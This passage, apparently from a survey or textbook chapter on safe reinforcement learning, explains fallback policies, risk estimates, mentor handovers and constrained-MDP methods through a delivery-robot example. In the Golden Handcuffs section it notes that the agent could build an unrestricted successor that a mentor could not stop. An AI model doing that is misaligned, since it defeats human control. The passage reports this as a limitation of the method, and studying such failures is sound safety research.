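The estimate has to look beyond the next step, because the action that makes an accident unavoidable may come long before the accident. Let *c*ₜ be 1 if the state at step *t* violates the safety condition and 0 otherwise, and suppose that an episode ends at the first violation. The risk value of taking action *a* in state *s*, and following policy π from then on, is

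*Q*ᵣᵢₛₖ(*s*, *a*) = E[*c*₀ + *γc*₁ + *γ*²*c*₂ + …]

The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, gives later violations less weight. At most one term in the sum can be non-zero, because the episode ends at the first violation. With *γ* = 1, the risk value is therefore the probability that a violation ever happens. With *γ* = 0.95, a violation that is certain to happen in ten steps counts as 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6.

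The sum has no fixed end, but it can be rewritten in terms of the next step. If the present state is a violation, the value is 1 and nothing follows. If it isn't, the first term is 0, and the rest is *γ* times the same sum started one step later. Writing *c* for the present state's label, *s′* for the next state and *a′* for the action π takes there,

*Q*ᵣᵢₛₖ(*s*, *a*) = *c* + (1 − *c*) *γ* E[*Q*ᵣᵢₛₖ(*s′*, *a′*)]

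This is a Bellman equation, the standard tool of reinforcement learning, applied to danger instead of reward. To learn *Q*ᵣᵢₛₖ, a computer calculates the right-hand side for recorded steps using its current estimates, then adjusts a neural network to bring the left-hand side closer to it. After many repetitions, high values spread backwards from accidents to the actions that led to them.

Suppose that when the delivery robot is at the edge of the kerb, its usual behaviour ends in an accident 20% of the time and otherwise takes it permanently out of danger. With *γ* = 0.9, the risk value at the edge is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Turning towards the kerb brings the robot to the edge half the time and is otherwise harmless, so the turn has a risk value of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.081. The true probability of an accident after the turn is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so an operator with a tolerance of 0.09 would want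 the fallback to take over before the turn, but the discounted estimate is too low to trigger it.

The task policy acts if the estimated risk of its proposed action, *Q*ᵣᵢₛₖ, is at most a tolerance *ε*. Otherwise, the fallback acts. The basic version is unlatched. It has no separate return rule, so the task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action whose estimated risk is within the tolerance.

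### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues built Recovery RL around this rule. It trains a network to estimate future violations and uses the estimate to choose which of two policies acts. Earlier work by Srinivasan and colleagues also trained such a network, but used it to change what the task policy learned. In Recovery RL, the task policy learns only to earn reward, and the fallback, called the recovery policy, learns only to lower the risk value. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that a single policy trained on both goals often does worse, because it must explore to learn a new task but limit exploration to stay safe.

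The network needs examples of violations, but letting the robot collect them all by accident would cause the violations the method is meant to prevent. Training therefore starts with recorded violations, which people can stage under supervision or take from the robot's earlier work on other tasks. The recordings don't have to show the task done well. Training continues for both the risk estimate and the recovery policy once the robot starts work.

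When the fallback steps in, Recovery RL trains the task policy as if its own proposed action had produced the result. This is one of the two schemes that Alshiekh and colleagues considered for post-posed shields. For example, if the task policy proposes steering towards the kerb and the fallback steers safely away, the task policy learns that steering towards the kerb results in a safe turn away from it.

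Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five methods that build safety into task learning. On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a physical surgical robot that used camera images to avoid obstacles, it was three times that of the next best method. These figures are relative, so a robot could have the best ratio and still have too many accidents for its operator.

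### Whose future behaviour the estimate assumes

An action's risk value depends on the policy π that acts afterwards. Recovery RL uses the combined policy, meaning the task policy with its overrides. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead calculates the risk as if the backup policy took over immediately after the proposed action. Suppose an action leads to a state where the risk of an accident is 0.1% under the backup policy and 5% under the combined policy. With a tolerance of 1%, Recovery RL would block the action and RECREG would allow it. Goodall and Belardinelli consider Recovery RL's extra interventions unnecessary, and their criterion is closer to the idea of a recoverable state.

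But a rule that assumes the agent will be cautious later can, like probabilistic shields, allow a small risk repeatedly. RECREG therefore gives each step *t* a tolerance *ε*ₜ and requires the tolerances to sum to at most the overall limit *ε*. Any accident that follows a task action has a last task action before it. The check at that step ensured that the chance of an accident, with the backup policy in control from then on, was below *ε*ₜ. Summed over all steps, these chances are at most *ε*, however badly the task policy behaves. This bound excludes any risk that the backup policy carries from the start, before the task policy has acted. Dividing the limit equally among the steps is simple but, as Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge, usually too cautious. They prefer a running budget from which the agent subtracts only the immediate risk of each step.

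RECREG also assigns credit differently from Recovery RL. It gives every rejected action a value of zero, the lowest possible when rewards are never negative. If the task policy instead got the reward that follows a rescue, it might keep proposing the dangerous action that led to the rescue.

The proof requires the check itself to be correct. If the agent has to learn the transition probabilities from experience, the number of visits it needs to each combination of state and action grows in proportion to

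(*H*/*ε′*)² × |S| × log(|A||S|/*δ*)

*H* is the number of steps within which danger must appear, *ε′* is the permitted error, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and *δ* is the chance that the estimate fails. With 10 steps, an error of 1% and 100 states, the first two factors come to 100 million visits to each combination, including the dangerous ones. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had pointed out that in earlier work of this kind, an agent must observe the failures it is supposed to avoid in order to know every transition probability approximately.

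Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with ProbShield, another method with formal guarantees, on four small tasks. With the probabilities given, RECREG earned more reward on all four and met the safety threshold on three. On the fourth, a media-streaming task, it was safe in 95.1% of episodes against a target of 96%, which is within the margin of error. They also built a version for the submarine game *Seaquest* that learns its own model from the screen. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. This version had a low violation rate and scored higher than the alternatives, but its guarantee holds only if the learned model is accurate.

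### Calling a stronger policy

A fallback can also be better at the job than the task policy but kept in reserve because it takes more compute to run. In *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026), a simulated robot arm normally runs a policy with 450 million parameters and calls one about nine times larger when the smaller one seems likely to fail. The monitor is a probe, a small network that reads the smaller policy's internal activations while that policy computes the next movements. Chen trained the probe on the early part of recorded runs, labelled by whether each run failed. Given one run that will fail and one that will succeed, the probe gives the failing run the higher risk score about 76% of the time.

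After a handover, the larger policy keeps control for at least three blocks of ten movements. Control returns to the small policy only once the risk score has stayed below a second, lower threshold.

Chen ran 700 simulated episodes, repeating each from the same starting position under different switching rules. The small policy alone failed in 646 of the 700 episodes.

| When the larger policy takes over | Failures rescued, of 646 | Successes spoiled, of 54 |
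|---|---|---|
| When the probe raises an alarm | 65 (10.1%) | 10 |
| Equally often, at moments chosen without the probe | 30 (4.6%) | 17 |
| At random moments, at the same rate | 33 (5.1%) | 10 |

With the probe, the larger policy was active for 38% of steps. The other two rules used it about as much, so their lower scores are good evidence that timing matters, not just extra computing power. The size of the effect is less certain. The simulator didn't always give the same result when Chen repeated an episode, and across 2,000 resamplings of the available results, the typical advantage over the second rule was 2.5 percentage points instead of 5.4.

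Two other comparisons are less favourable. Running the larger policy throughout rescued 31.9% of the failures. Returning to an earlier checkpoint and letting the same small policy try again rescued 15.5%. Chen had set out to beat that kind of retry, but in this test it helped more than switching to the larger policy partway through.

Chen also cites a study of language models in which a highly accurate predictor of failure lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points, because the interventions disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

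### A second agent that pays to intervene

To decide whether a handover is worthwhile, an agent can compare what would happen with and without it. Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, train a Safety Agent to do this. At each step it sees the action that the Task Agent proposes and either lets it go ahead or substitutes its own. Its objective is to maximise

E[Σ *γ*ᵗ(−*L*ₜ − *c* × *I*ₜ)]

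where *L*ₜ is the safety cost at step *t*, *I*ₜ is 1 if the Safety Agent intervenes and 0 if it doesn't, and *c* is a fixed price per intervention. The best plan is to intervene whenever the expected reduction in future safety costs is greater than *c*. The Task Agent cares only about reward.

At the delivery robot's crossing, suppose the penalty is 1 for an accident and 0.01 for an intervention. The Safety Agent stops the robot at a busy road, where stopping prevents an expected loss of 0.02, but not at a clear road, where it would prevent a loss of only 0.001. Any intervention penalty between 0.001 and 0.02 gives the rule "wait when busy", and above 0.02 the Safety Agent never acts. The designer therefore still chooses how much risk to accept, but by setting a penalty instead of a threshold.

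Mguni and colleagues describe this as a Markov game, a model in which several agents with separate goals influence the same system. Here both agents are parts of one robot. The game represents the drivers at the crossing only through the transition probabilities, which stay fixed while the two agents learn. The proof of convergence therefore doesn't cover drivers who are still learning how the robot behaves.

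In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) also treat another part of the same system as the worst-case opponent. They train an emergency controller to keep the system in a safe set for as long as possible, and they judge it against the worst action the regular controller could take. Its protection therefore doesn't depend on the regular controller behaving sensibly.

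Mguni and colleagues tested DESTA on small problems. In one, an agent crosses a network of one-way paths to reach a reward of 100, losing 5 per step. The shortest path passes through a danger zone where each stop has a 50% chance of a penalty of 100. DESTA found the shortest safe route, for a total reward of 70, faster than six standard methods, which tended to go through the danger zone. The researchers also added a Safety Agent to an unsafe policy they had already trained, and the combined system solved the problem quickly and safely.

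Learning the values and the intervention rule at the same time proved unstable in practice, so Mguni and colleagues trained a separate network to decide when to intervene. The convergence proof therefore doesn't directly cover the version they tested.

### Estimates in unfamiliar states

Every method so far that learns its risk estimate from data is less accurate in the situations where a fallback is most valuable. The estimate is most accurate in situations that occur often in the data, but data on near-accidents are scarce because people try to avoid them, and there may be none at all for a completely new situation.

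In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) measured the problem on a real robot arm that plugs a USB connector into a socket on a motherboard. They scored monitors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe runs the monitor flags and the share of safe runs it clears, so guessing scores 0.5. A monitor that estimated only risk scored 0.70 under familiar conditions and 0.58 when they added distracting objects or rearranged the cables.

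To address this, Shithil and Liu use a network that outputs both a risk estimate and its uncertainty, which measures how little evidence supports the estimate. Training penalises wrong estimates more heavily when the network's output indicates strong evidence. The fallback takes control if *either* the risk or the uncertainty is above its threshold. Shithil and Liu set both thresholds in advance, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. The fallback learned from 200 recordings of a person steering the arm out of trouble by remote control.

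They trained the arm with each method in three sessions of three hours, and then tested the final policy in 50 attempts per session.

| Training method | Successful insertions | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 71% | 56 |
| Fallback on high risk, standard network | 68% | 35 |
| Fallback on high risk, SEVI's network | 66% | 32 |
| Fallback on high risk or high uncertainty | 83% | 15 |

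The last two rows use the same kind of network, so the improvement between them comes from also handing over when the risk estimate is uncertain. On two simulated tasks, the same change reduced unsafe events by 34% and 14%.

Under unfamiliar conditions, the full system's balanced accuracy was 0.74, clearly better than 0.58, but it still missed 43% of the unsafe runs. The changes in conditions were also mild compared with those a robot might meet outside a laboratory. Measured uncertainty fell as Shithil and Liu added training data from one region, which suggests that it reflects lack of experience. They give no formal guarantee and report that control can switch back and forth repeatedly early in training.

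Another difficulty arises when the fallback learns to lower the same risk estimate that triggers it, as in Recovery RL and SEVI. If the estimate is wrong about some region, the trigger may fire too late and the fallback may then steer the agent towards danger. Shithil and Liu make this less likely by keeping the fallback close to the human demonstrations.

The glucose controller of Liu and colleagues illustrates why predicted risk can't replace a measure of uncertainty. It has several networks that estimate the long-term value of each dose. If the predicted risk of a dose is *ρ*, the controller values that dose at

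(1 − *ρ*) × highest estimate + *ρ* × lowest estimate

The controller is therefore cautious about doses it predicts to be risky, which is sensible when the prediction is right. In an unfamiliar situation, however, the predicted risk could be too low while the networks disagree widely. The controller would then rely on the most optimistic network.

### Pessimism and precedent

A pessimistic agent assumes that a new situation may be disastrous until experience shows otherwise. Cohen and Hutter's agent assigns probabilities to a set of possible models of the world and updates those probabilities from experience. It selects just enough of the most probable models to cover, for example, 95% of the total probability. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

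On its own, such an agent would hardly ever try anything new. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, who can act on its behalf. The agent samples one plausible model of the world and one of the mentor. It defers if the mentor's expected value under those models exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. Their "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem shows that, for any event in a chosen class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will with high probability never be the first to cause it, and the designers don't have to list the events.

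### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar result more simply. Their agent maximises expected reward across every environment that a computer program could simulate, giving more weight to shorter programs. The true rewards are always between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow an imagined loss, a reward of −*L*, where *L* is large. An agent used to rewards near 1 has little to gain from a novel scheme and a lot to lose if the scheme leads to −*L*.

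The agent's value, written *V*, is its expected future reward, discounted by *γ* and scaled so that a constant reward of 1 gives a value of 1. At each step *t*, control works as follows:

1. If a mentor's period of control is still running, the mentor acts.
2. If not, the agent calculates *V*. If *V* is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action for this step.
3. Whatever *V* is, with probability *t*^(−1/3) a randomly chosen mentor takes over for (ln *t*)/(6(1 − *γ*)) steps.
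4. If neither condition applies, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

Real experience could never produce a value as low as −1. The threshold therefore responds to what the agent still considers possible. Suppose the agent gives probability *p* to receiving −*L* at every step from now on. Its value is then at most

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−*L*) = 1 − (*L* + 1)*p*

This is −1 or lower whenever *p* is at least 2/(*L* + 1). If *L* is 999, the agent hands control to a mentor even when *p* is as low as 0.2%.

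**Unprecedented events.** The agent's models include ones in which everything happens as it has so far until some event *E* occurs, after which the reward is −*L* forever. As long as *E* hasn't happened, these models predict as well as the ones they copy, so experience can't rule them out. Their share of the probability depends mainly on how long a program is needed to recognise *E*. Let *K*(*E*) be the length of the shortest such program in bits. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant *C* for which, if

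*L* ≥ 2^(*K*(*E*) + *C*),

the optimising policy never triggers *E* until a mentor has done so. An action that triggered *E* for the first time would bring the value down to −1 or lower, and the policy acts only when its best action has a value above −1. If a mentor triggers *E* first, a mentor also keeps control for the next step and could use it to shut the agent down.

**The number of safety handovers.** An agent this suspicious might be expected to call for help constantly, but the expected number of steps on which *V* is −1 or lower is at most

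(*L*/(1 − *γ*)) × ln(1/*w*)

where *w* is the probability that the agent gives to the true environment at the start. To reach −1, the agent must put a discounted probability of at least 1/*L* on negative rewards. They never come, so every such prediction is a mistake, and each mistake moves probability towards models that don't make it. The total of these mistakes is limited. The number of safety handovers therefore stays finite however long the agent runs, though it can be very large. With *L* = 999, *γ* = 0.99 and a true environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 69 million steps.

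With the safety trigger alone, the agent wouldn't learn useful strategies that only the mentors know, so mentors also take control for random periods to provide safe exploration. These periods become rarer but longer, and their share of the time slowly tends to zero. With *γ* = 0.99, mentors would control about 70% of steps around the millionth step, and still about a quarter around the billionth.

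Ebtekar and Cohen prove a regret bound, which limits the expected number of steps in the first *T* at which the agent's prospects are worse than the best mentor's by more than a fixed margin. For any such margin, the bound grows more slowly than *T*, at a rate close to *T*^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million steps. But its constants are large. With *L* = 999 and *γ* = 0.99, one term is about 8 × 10¹⁵ multiplied by ln(1/*w*), so the bound gives no useful information about a run of realistic length. It also compares the agent and the mentor from the situation the agent has already reached. If the agent's earlier choices had made that situation irreparable, both would have poor prospects and the agent would show no regret.

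### What the handcuffs cost

No computer can run this agent, because it would have to weigh every possible program. Cohen and Hutter showed how to adapt the idea to events that a program can recognise quickly, but the resulting algorithm is still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope neural networks can approximate the agent, and say experiments are needed to find out whether it can be both safe and useful.

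Each extra bit in an event's description also doubles the *L* needed to protect against it, which doubles the limit on safety handovers. An event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an *L* of more than 10³⁰. The protection covers only events that can be recognised from the agent's own record of actions, observations and rewards, so it doesn't cover harms that leave no trace in that record.

The agent can't tell good novelty from bad. If curing a disease requires something that no mentor has done and that a short program can recognise, the theorem rules that out as firmly as it would a catastrophe. The agent may still outperform its mentors by making better use of familiar actions. More adventurous mentors would give the agent more freedom, but someone would first have to establish that those mentors are safe.

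Another problem is that the optimising policy plans as though no mentor will ever take over. It could build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

The agent is protected only against events that its mentors never cause. Mentors may also have to take over in situations that they would never have got into themselves. For example, a careful driver who takes the wheel halfway through someone else's overtaking manoeuvre may have no safe option left. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge this problem and leave open how feasible it is for mentors to avoid causing harm when they have to deal with the consequences of other policies' actions.

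## Limit total risk and mix policies over time

Some harms matter mainly in total. A firm with a thousand delivery robots will have minor collisions every year, and its bill depends on how many. A limit on the risk of each step controls that total poorly. Suppose the operator of the robot at the crossing forbids any step with a risk above 1%. The fallback then acts whenever the road is busy, and the robot earns 8.8 points a round at an average risk of 0.08%. If the operator would accept an average of 0.2%, 60% of that allowance is unused. On a worse route, where every crossing carried a risk of 0.9%, the same step limit would permit all of them, and the average risk would be more than four times what the operator would accept.

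The operator can instead limit the average and let the robot spend the allowance where it earns most. A clear crossing gains 6 points over waiting for a risk of 0.1%, while a busy one gains the same 6 points for 2%, so the robot should take every clear crossing before any busy one. If the task policy also acts in a share *x* of the busy rounds, the average risk is

0.08% + 0.2 × *x* × 2%

This reaches 0.2% when *x* is 30%. The reward is then 8.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 6 = 9.16 points a round.

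The extra reward comes from six rounds in every hundred, and all six break the step limit, since each carries a 2% risk. Over a shift of 100 rounds they add 36 points and 0.12 expected accidents, so the operator is in effect accepting an accident for every 300 points. Anyone who would give up more than that to prevent an accident should set a lower limit. (This budget counts accidents, and the operator fixes it in advance. A reserve built from past reward works differently.)

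### The best policy as a linear program

In a constrained Markov decision process, write *c*(*s*, *a*) for the cost of action *a* in state *s*, and *d* for the limit on average cost. There may be several costs, each with its own limit. Searching through policies directly is awkward, because changing the policy in one state alters how often the system visits the others. The classical solution, which Chen and colleagues describe, is to choose the frequencies instead. Let *ν*(*s*, *a*) be the share of time the system spends in state *s* taking action *a*, with later steps discounted by *γ*. The problem is then to maximise

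Σ *r*(*s*, *a*) *ν*(*s*, *a*)

subject to three conditions:

- Σ *c*(*s*, *a*) *ν*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *d*
- Σₐ *ν*(*s′*, *a*) = (1 − *γ*) *μ*(*s′*) + *γ* Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *ν*(*s*, *a*) for every state *s′*
- *ν*(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0

Here *μ*(*s′*) is the probability of starting in *s′*. The middle condition requires the time spent in a state to match the time accounted for by starting there or arriving from elsewhere. The objective and constraints are linear in *ν*, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve. In state *s*, the resulting policy takes action *a* with probability *ν*(*s*, *a*) divided by the sum of *ν* over all actions in *s*.

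The road is clear 80% of the time whatever the robot does, so the bookkeeping condition only requires the frequencies of crossing and waiting to sum to 0.8 for clear roads and 0.2 for busy ones. In the best solution, the robot crosses a clear road in 80% of rounds, crosses a busy one in 6% and waits at a busy one in 14%. It therefore crosses in 6/20, or 30%, of the rounds when the road is busy, as found above.

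No policy that always takes the same action in a given state can match this. The robot has only four such policies. Always crossing and crossing only busy roads both exceed the limit, and the better of the other two, crossing only clear roads, reaches only 8.8. An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy without randomness, but a cost limit can fall between the costs of two such policies, and the agent must then mix them to use the whole allowance.

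An optimal policy needs to mix actions in at most one state. If a linear program has an optimum, it has one in which the number of non-zero variables is at most the number of constraints, not counting the requirement that variables be non-negative. Here there is one constraint per state and one for the cost. Every state the system visits needs a non-zero variable for at least one action, so at most one non-zero variable is left for a second action.

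The method requires explicit transition probabilities, and the program becomes too large to solve when there are very many states. The method also relies on the frequencies staying the same. If half of all rounds became busy and the robot kept crossing in 30% of the busy rounds, its average risk would rise to 0.35%. Under the step limit, the same change would lower the risk to 0.05%, because the robot would wait more often.

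### One draw per round or one per shift

The robot could choose at random at each busy road, crossing with probability 30%. Or it could choose once at the start of each shift, picking "always cross" with probability 30% and "wait when busy" with probability 70%. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, use the term "mixed policy" for a policy drawn at random once and followed for a whole episode.

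| When the robot draws | Reward per round | Expected accidents in a shift of 100 rounds | Chance of any accident in a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| At each busy road | 9.16 | 0.2 in every shift | 18.1% |
| Once per shift | 9.16 | 0.08 in 70% of shifts, 0.48 in 30% | 16.8% |

The averages are the same. Drawing once gathers the accidents into fewer shifts, which slightly lowers the chance that a given shift has any, but three shifts in ten then run at more than twice the limit. An operator who has to answer for each shift separately should draw at each road. (In both cases the randomness only serves to use up the allowance. Randomising to influence other drivers is another matter.)

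Converting one kind of mixing into the other is easy here because crossing doesn't affect the next round's traffic. Chen and colleagues point out that, in general, averaging two policies' action probabilities does not average their costs. Suppose a robot passes two junctions, and the only hazard is on the route that goes left and then right. One policy always turns left and the other always turns right, so a robot that picks one policy at the start never meets the hazard. A robot that tosses a coin at each junction meets it a quarter of the time. The correct conversion weights each policy's action by how often that policy visits the state. Only the left-turning policy reaches the second junction on the left, so the converted policy tosses a coin at the first junction and then turns the same way again.

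### A price on accidents

Many practical algorithms replace the limit with a price. If *R*(π) and *C*(π) are a policy's average reward and cost, and *λ* is the price of one unit of cost, the Lagrangian is

*L*(π, *λ*) = *R*(π) − *λ*(*C*(π) − *d*)

*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) treats this as a repeated game between two parts of the same program. One part picks the policy that maximizes *L* for the current multiplier *λ*. The other reduces *L* by raising *λ* when the cost is above the limit and lowering *λ* when the cost is below it. Choosing the policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with *λ* times the cost subtracted from the reward, so any standard algorithm will work.

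For the robot, crossing a busy road gains 6 points and incurs a penalty of 0.02*λ*, so it is worthwhile whenever *λ* is below 300. (Crossing a clear road remains worthwhile up to 6,000.) Below 300, the policy player always crosses, the average risk is 0.48%, and *λ* rises. Above 300, it waits when the road is busy, the average risk is 0.08%, and *λ* falls. Suppose each update changes *λ* by 10,000 times the risk minus the limit. Then *λ* rises by 28 after "always cross" and falls by 12 after "wait when busy". To stay near 300, *λ* must rise three times for every seven times it falls, so over the course of the game the player uses the two policies in the same 30:70 proportion as the best mixed policy.

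At a penalty of exactly 300, always crossing, waiting when busy and every mixture of the two have the same *L*, 9.16, so knowing the right penalty isn't enough to determine the right policy. The algorithm therefore returns the average of its history. Chen and colleagues note that without averaging, the process never converges in some cases. Their version makes one policy update between penalty changes instead of solving the whole problem each time, and its error still shrinks roughly in proportion to log(*T*)/√*T* over *T* iterations.

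DESTA, the two-agent method with a penalty per intervention, requires the designer to choose the penalty. Here the designer chooses a risk limit, and solving the game determines the penalty. The convergence proofs assume that some policy stays strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). A fallback well below the limit satisfies this condition and also caps the penalty. The fallback here, waiting, gives up at most 6 points a round and stays 0.2 percentage points below the limit, so the penalty never needs to exceed 6/0.002, or 3,000. If the fallback's risk were close to the limit, that cap would be far higher and learning could be slower.

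Le and colleagues designed their algorithm for recorded data, which may come from policies that broke the limits. The algorithm can evaluate a new policy without running it, but it has to estimate from what other policies did whether the new one would stay within the limits. They tested the method on a small navigation task and on a simulated racing car that had to drive smoothly and keep to its lane.

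### Steering the average into a target set

Miryoosefi and colleagues start from a more general problem. They record several measurements of each policy's behaviour and look for a mixed policy whose average measurements fall inside a target set. The set must be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The idea comes from David Blackwell's 1956 work on approachability. Blackwell studied repeated games in which each round produces a list of numbers instead of one, and when a player can steer the average list into a chosen set.

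For the robot, each policy is a point with a risk and a reward. Let the target be a risk of at most 0.2% and a reward of at least 9.1. "Wait when busy" earns too little and "always cross" is too risky, but any mixture with between 25% and 30% of "always cross" falls inside. The algorithm, called APPROPO, finds such mixtures as follows:

1. It chooses a weight for each measurement, according to how the policies so far have missed the target.
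2. It combines the weighted measurements into a single reward and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that does well on it.
3. It measures that policy, adjusts the weights and repeats.

The result is an equal mixture of all the policies found. If the target is reachable, the distance from the mixture's average to the target shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, down to a level set by errors in learning and measurement. The weights serve the same purpose as the multiplier in the Lagrangian game, but they can also enforce requirements other than simple upper or lower limits.

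The experiment used a small grid on which a simulated Mars rover had to reach a goal without hitting rocks. A random action replaced the rover's choice 5% of the time. The limit on the discounted probability of hitting a rock was 0.2. Miryoosefi and colleagues compared APPROPO with RCPO, an earlier method that also adjusts penalty weights, over 25 runs. APPROPO met the safety limit and reached a reward similar to RCPO's after a similar amount of experience, about 8,000 steps. In a second version, APPROPO also had to spread the rover's visits widely over part of the grid, and it did so. RCPO can't enforce that kind of requirement.

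The method improved on RCPO in the kinds of constraint it can handle, but it was no safer. A rover that may hit a rock one time in five falls far short of most safety requirements. The reward target was set slightly below RCPO's own result.

In *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Miryoosefi and Jin (2021) later showed that any algorithm for reaching a target set can also maximise reward under constraints. The algorithm searches for the best attainable reward by repeatedly halving the range where that reward could lie. The paper also bounded the number of episodes needed, which the 2019 paper had not done. For small state spaces, this bound grows in proportion to 1/*ε*², where *ε* is the permitted error, so halving the error raises the bound about fourfold.

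### Averages that hide violations

A mixed policy can satisfy the limit while a policy inside it does not. When the robot draws once per shift, it follows "always cross" on three days in ten, at a risk of 0.48% per round against a limit of 0.2%. The robot's caution on other days doesn't protect someone who uses the road on one of those three. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, warn that any single policy in such a mixture may violate the constraints significantly. The system also has to store every policy it might draw, a practical drawback noted in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026).

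The same thing can happen during learning, when each episode uses a different policy. Let *C*ₜ be the expected cost of the policy in episode *t*. Two ways of adding up the violations are

signed total = Σ (*C*ₜ − *d*)

positive total = Σ max(0, *C*ₜ − *d*)

In the signed total, episodes below the limit cancel out episodes above it. If the robot's price game runs for 1,000 shifts, 300 exceed the limit by 0.28 expected accidents each and 700 fall below it by 0.12 each. The signed total is zero, but the positive total, which counts only the amounts above the limit, is 84 expected accidents.

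*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) drew attention to this "cancellation of errors". It bounded the positive total for algorithms based on linear programs, but only the signed total for Lagrangian ones. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes the difference to oscillation, in which the Lagrange multiplier keeps overshooting, so individual policies may not come close to meeting the limit. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that an algorithm could have a signed total of zero and still be unsafe in every second episode. If a vehicle hits a wall in one episode, driving too carefully in the next does not undo the crash.

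They also showed this happening in a small, randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, where rewarding actions tended to break the constraint. The standard Lagrangian algorithm kept violating the constraint throughout the run, although its signed total looked better than their own method's. Changing its learning rate affected the speed of its oscillations but not their size.

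How much this matters depends on the harm. The firm that pays for minor collisions across a thousand robots has the same expected bill whether or not good days offset bad ones, so the signed total is the right measure for it. That measure is wrong for automated anaesthesia, an example given in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026), because a few severe breaches can do irreversible harm, however safely the controller treats later patients.

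### Guarantees for the final policy

One reply is to make the algorithm settle on a single policy that meets the limit on its own, so that nobody has to deploy a mixture. Researchers call this last-iterate convergence. Müller and colleagues achieve it by adding a small bonus for randomness (entropy) to the policy's objective and a small penalty on the size of the price. In the robot example, without the bonus, the best response jumps from always crossing a busy road to never crossing it as the price passes 300. With an entropy bonus of weight 0.1, the probability of crossing falls smoothly as the price rises, and the game can settle at a price of about 304, where that probability is 30%.

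In the random test problem, this regularised method's oscillations died down and it approached the best safe policy. Müller and colleagues had to choose its settings by experiment, because with the settings from their proof the benefit takes a great many episodes to appear. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extends such guarantees to larger problems in which the agent learns as it acts. In its synthetic test, the regularised version was also stable and the unregularised one oscillated more.

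The guarantees have become much stronger. Müller and colleagues' bound on the number of iterations needed to bring both the loss of reward and the violation below *ε* is proportional to 1/*ε*¹⁰, even when the algorithm can evaluate each policy exactly. Lu and colleagues reduce this to about 1/*ε*³·⁵ in a slightly different setting. For *ε* = 0.1, ignoring all other factors, the number falls from ten billion to about 3,200. Updating the policy twice, instead of once, for each change in the penalty weight lowers the exponent from 3.5 to 2.75, and it approaches 2 as the number of updates grows. Lu and colleagues also drop an assumption in many earlier proofs that the system might start in any state.

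Using a single final policy resolves the objection to mixtures, but it doesn't make every step safe. The robot's best single policy still crosses in 30% of busy rounds, at a risk of 2%. This solution also applies only at the end of learning.

### Bounds that rule out cancellation

To protect people during learning, the sum of the positive violations has to stay small. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) explains that this measure prevents an agent from making up for large early violations by playing very safe policies later.

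Müller and colleagues proved the first such bound for an efficient algorithm that updates the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together. Over *K* episodes, the total violation, counting only episodes that exceed the limit, grows no faster than about *K*^0.93. The share of episodes with a violation above any fixed size must therefore shrink towards zero, but may do so very slowly. For a million episodes, *K*^0.93 is about 380,000 before any constants, so the bound guarantees little over a run of realistic length.

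Zuo and colleagues keep the positive total almost constant, however long the run, by aiming below the true limit at first. For the robot, this could mean starting with a target of 0.1% instead of 0.2%. It would cross in 5% of busy rounds and earn 8.86 points at first, then work up towards 30% and 9.16 points as its estimates improved. The margin has to shrink slowly enough to cover the remaining error in each episode, because staying below the limit in one episode can't make up for exceeding it in another. This caution reduces reward. The bound on lost reward grows as *T*^(5/6), which is 100,000 for a million episodes, again before constants. Some methods that guarantee only an average policy have bounds that grow as √*T*, or 1,000.

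Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, consider a supervisor that picks one controller from a library before each episode, after seeing conditions such as a drone's payload or a weather forecast. In the usual Lagrangian method, the penalty weight on cost depends on past costs, so a run of low-cost episodes lowers the weight and allows high-cost episodes later. Pandit and colleagues instead calculate a new weight for each episode from current estimates. The weight is zero if the estimated cost is within the limit, and otherwise just high enough to bring the cost down to the limit. If the estimated cost jumps from above the limit to below it as the weight rises, as it does for the robot at a weight of 300, the supervisor mixes the choices on either side of the jump.

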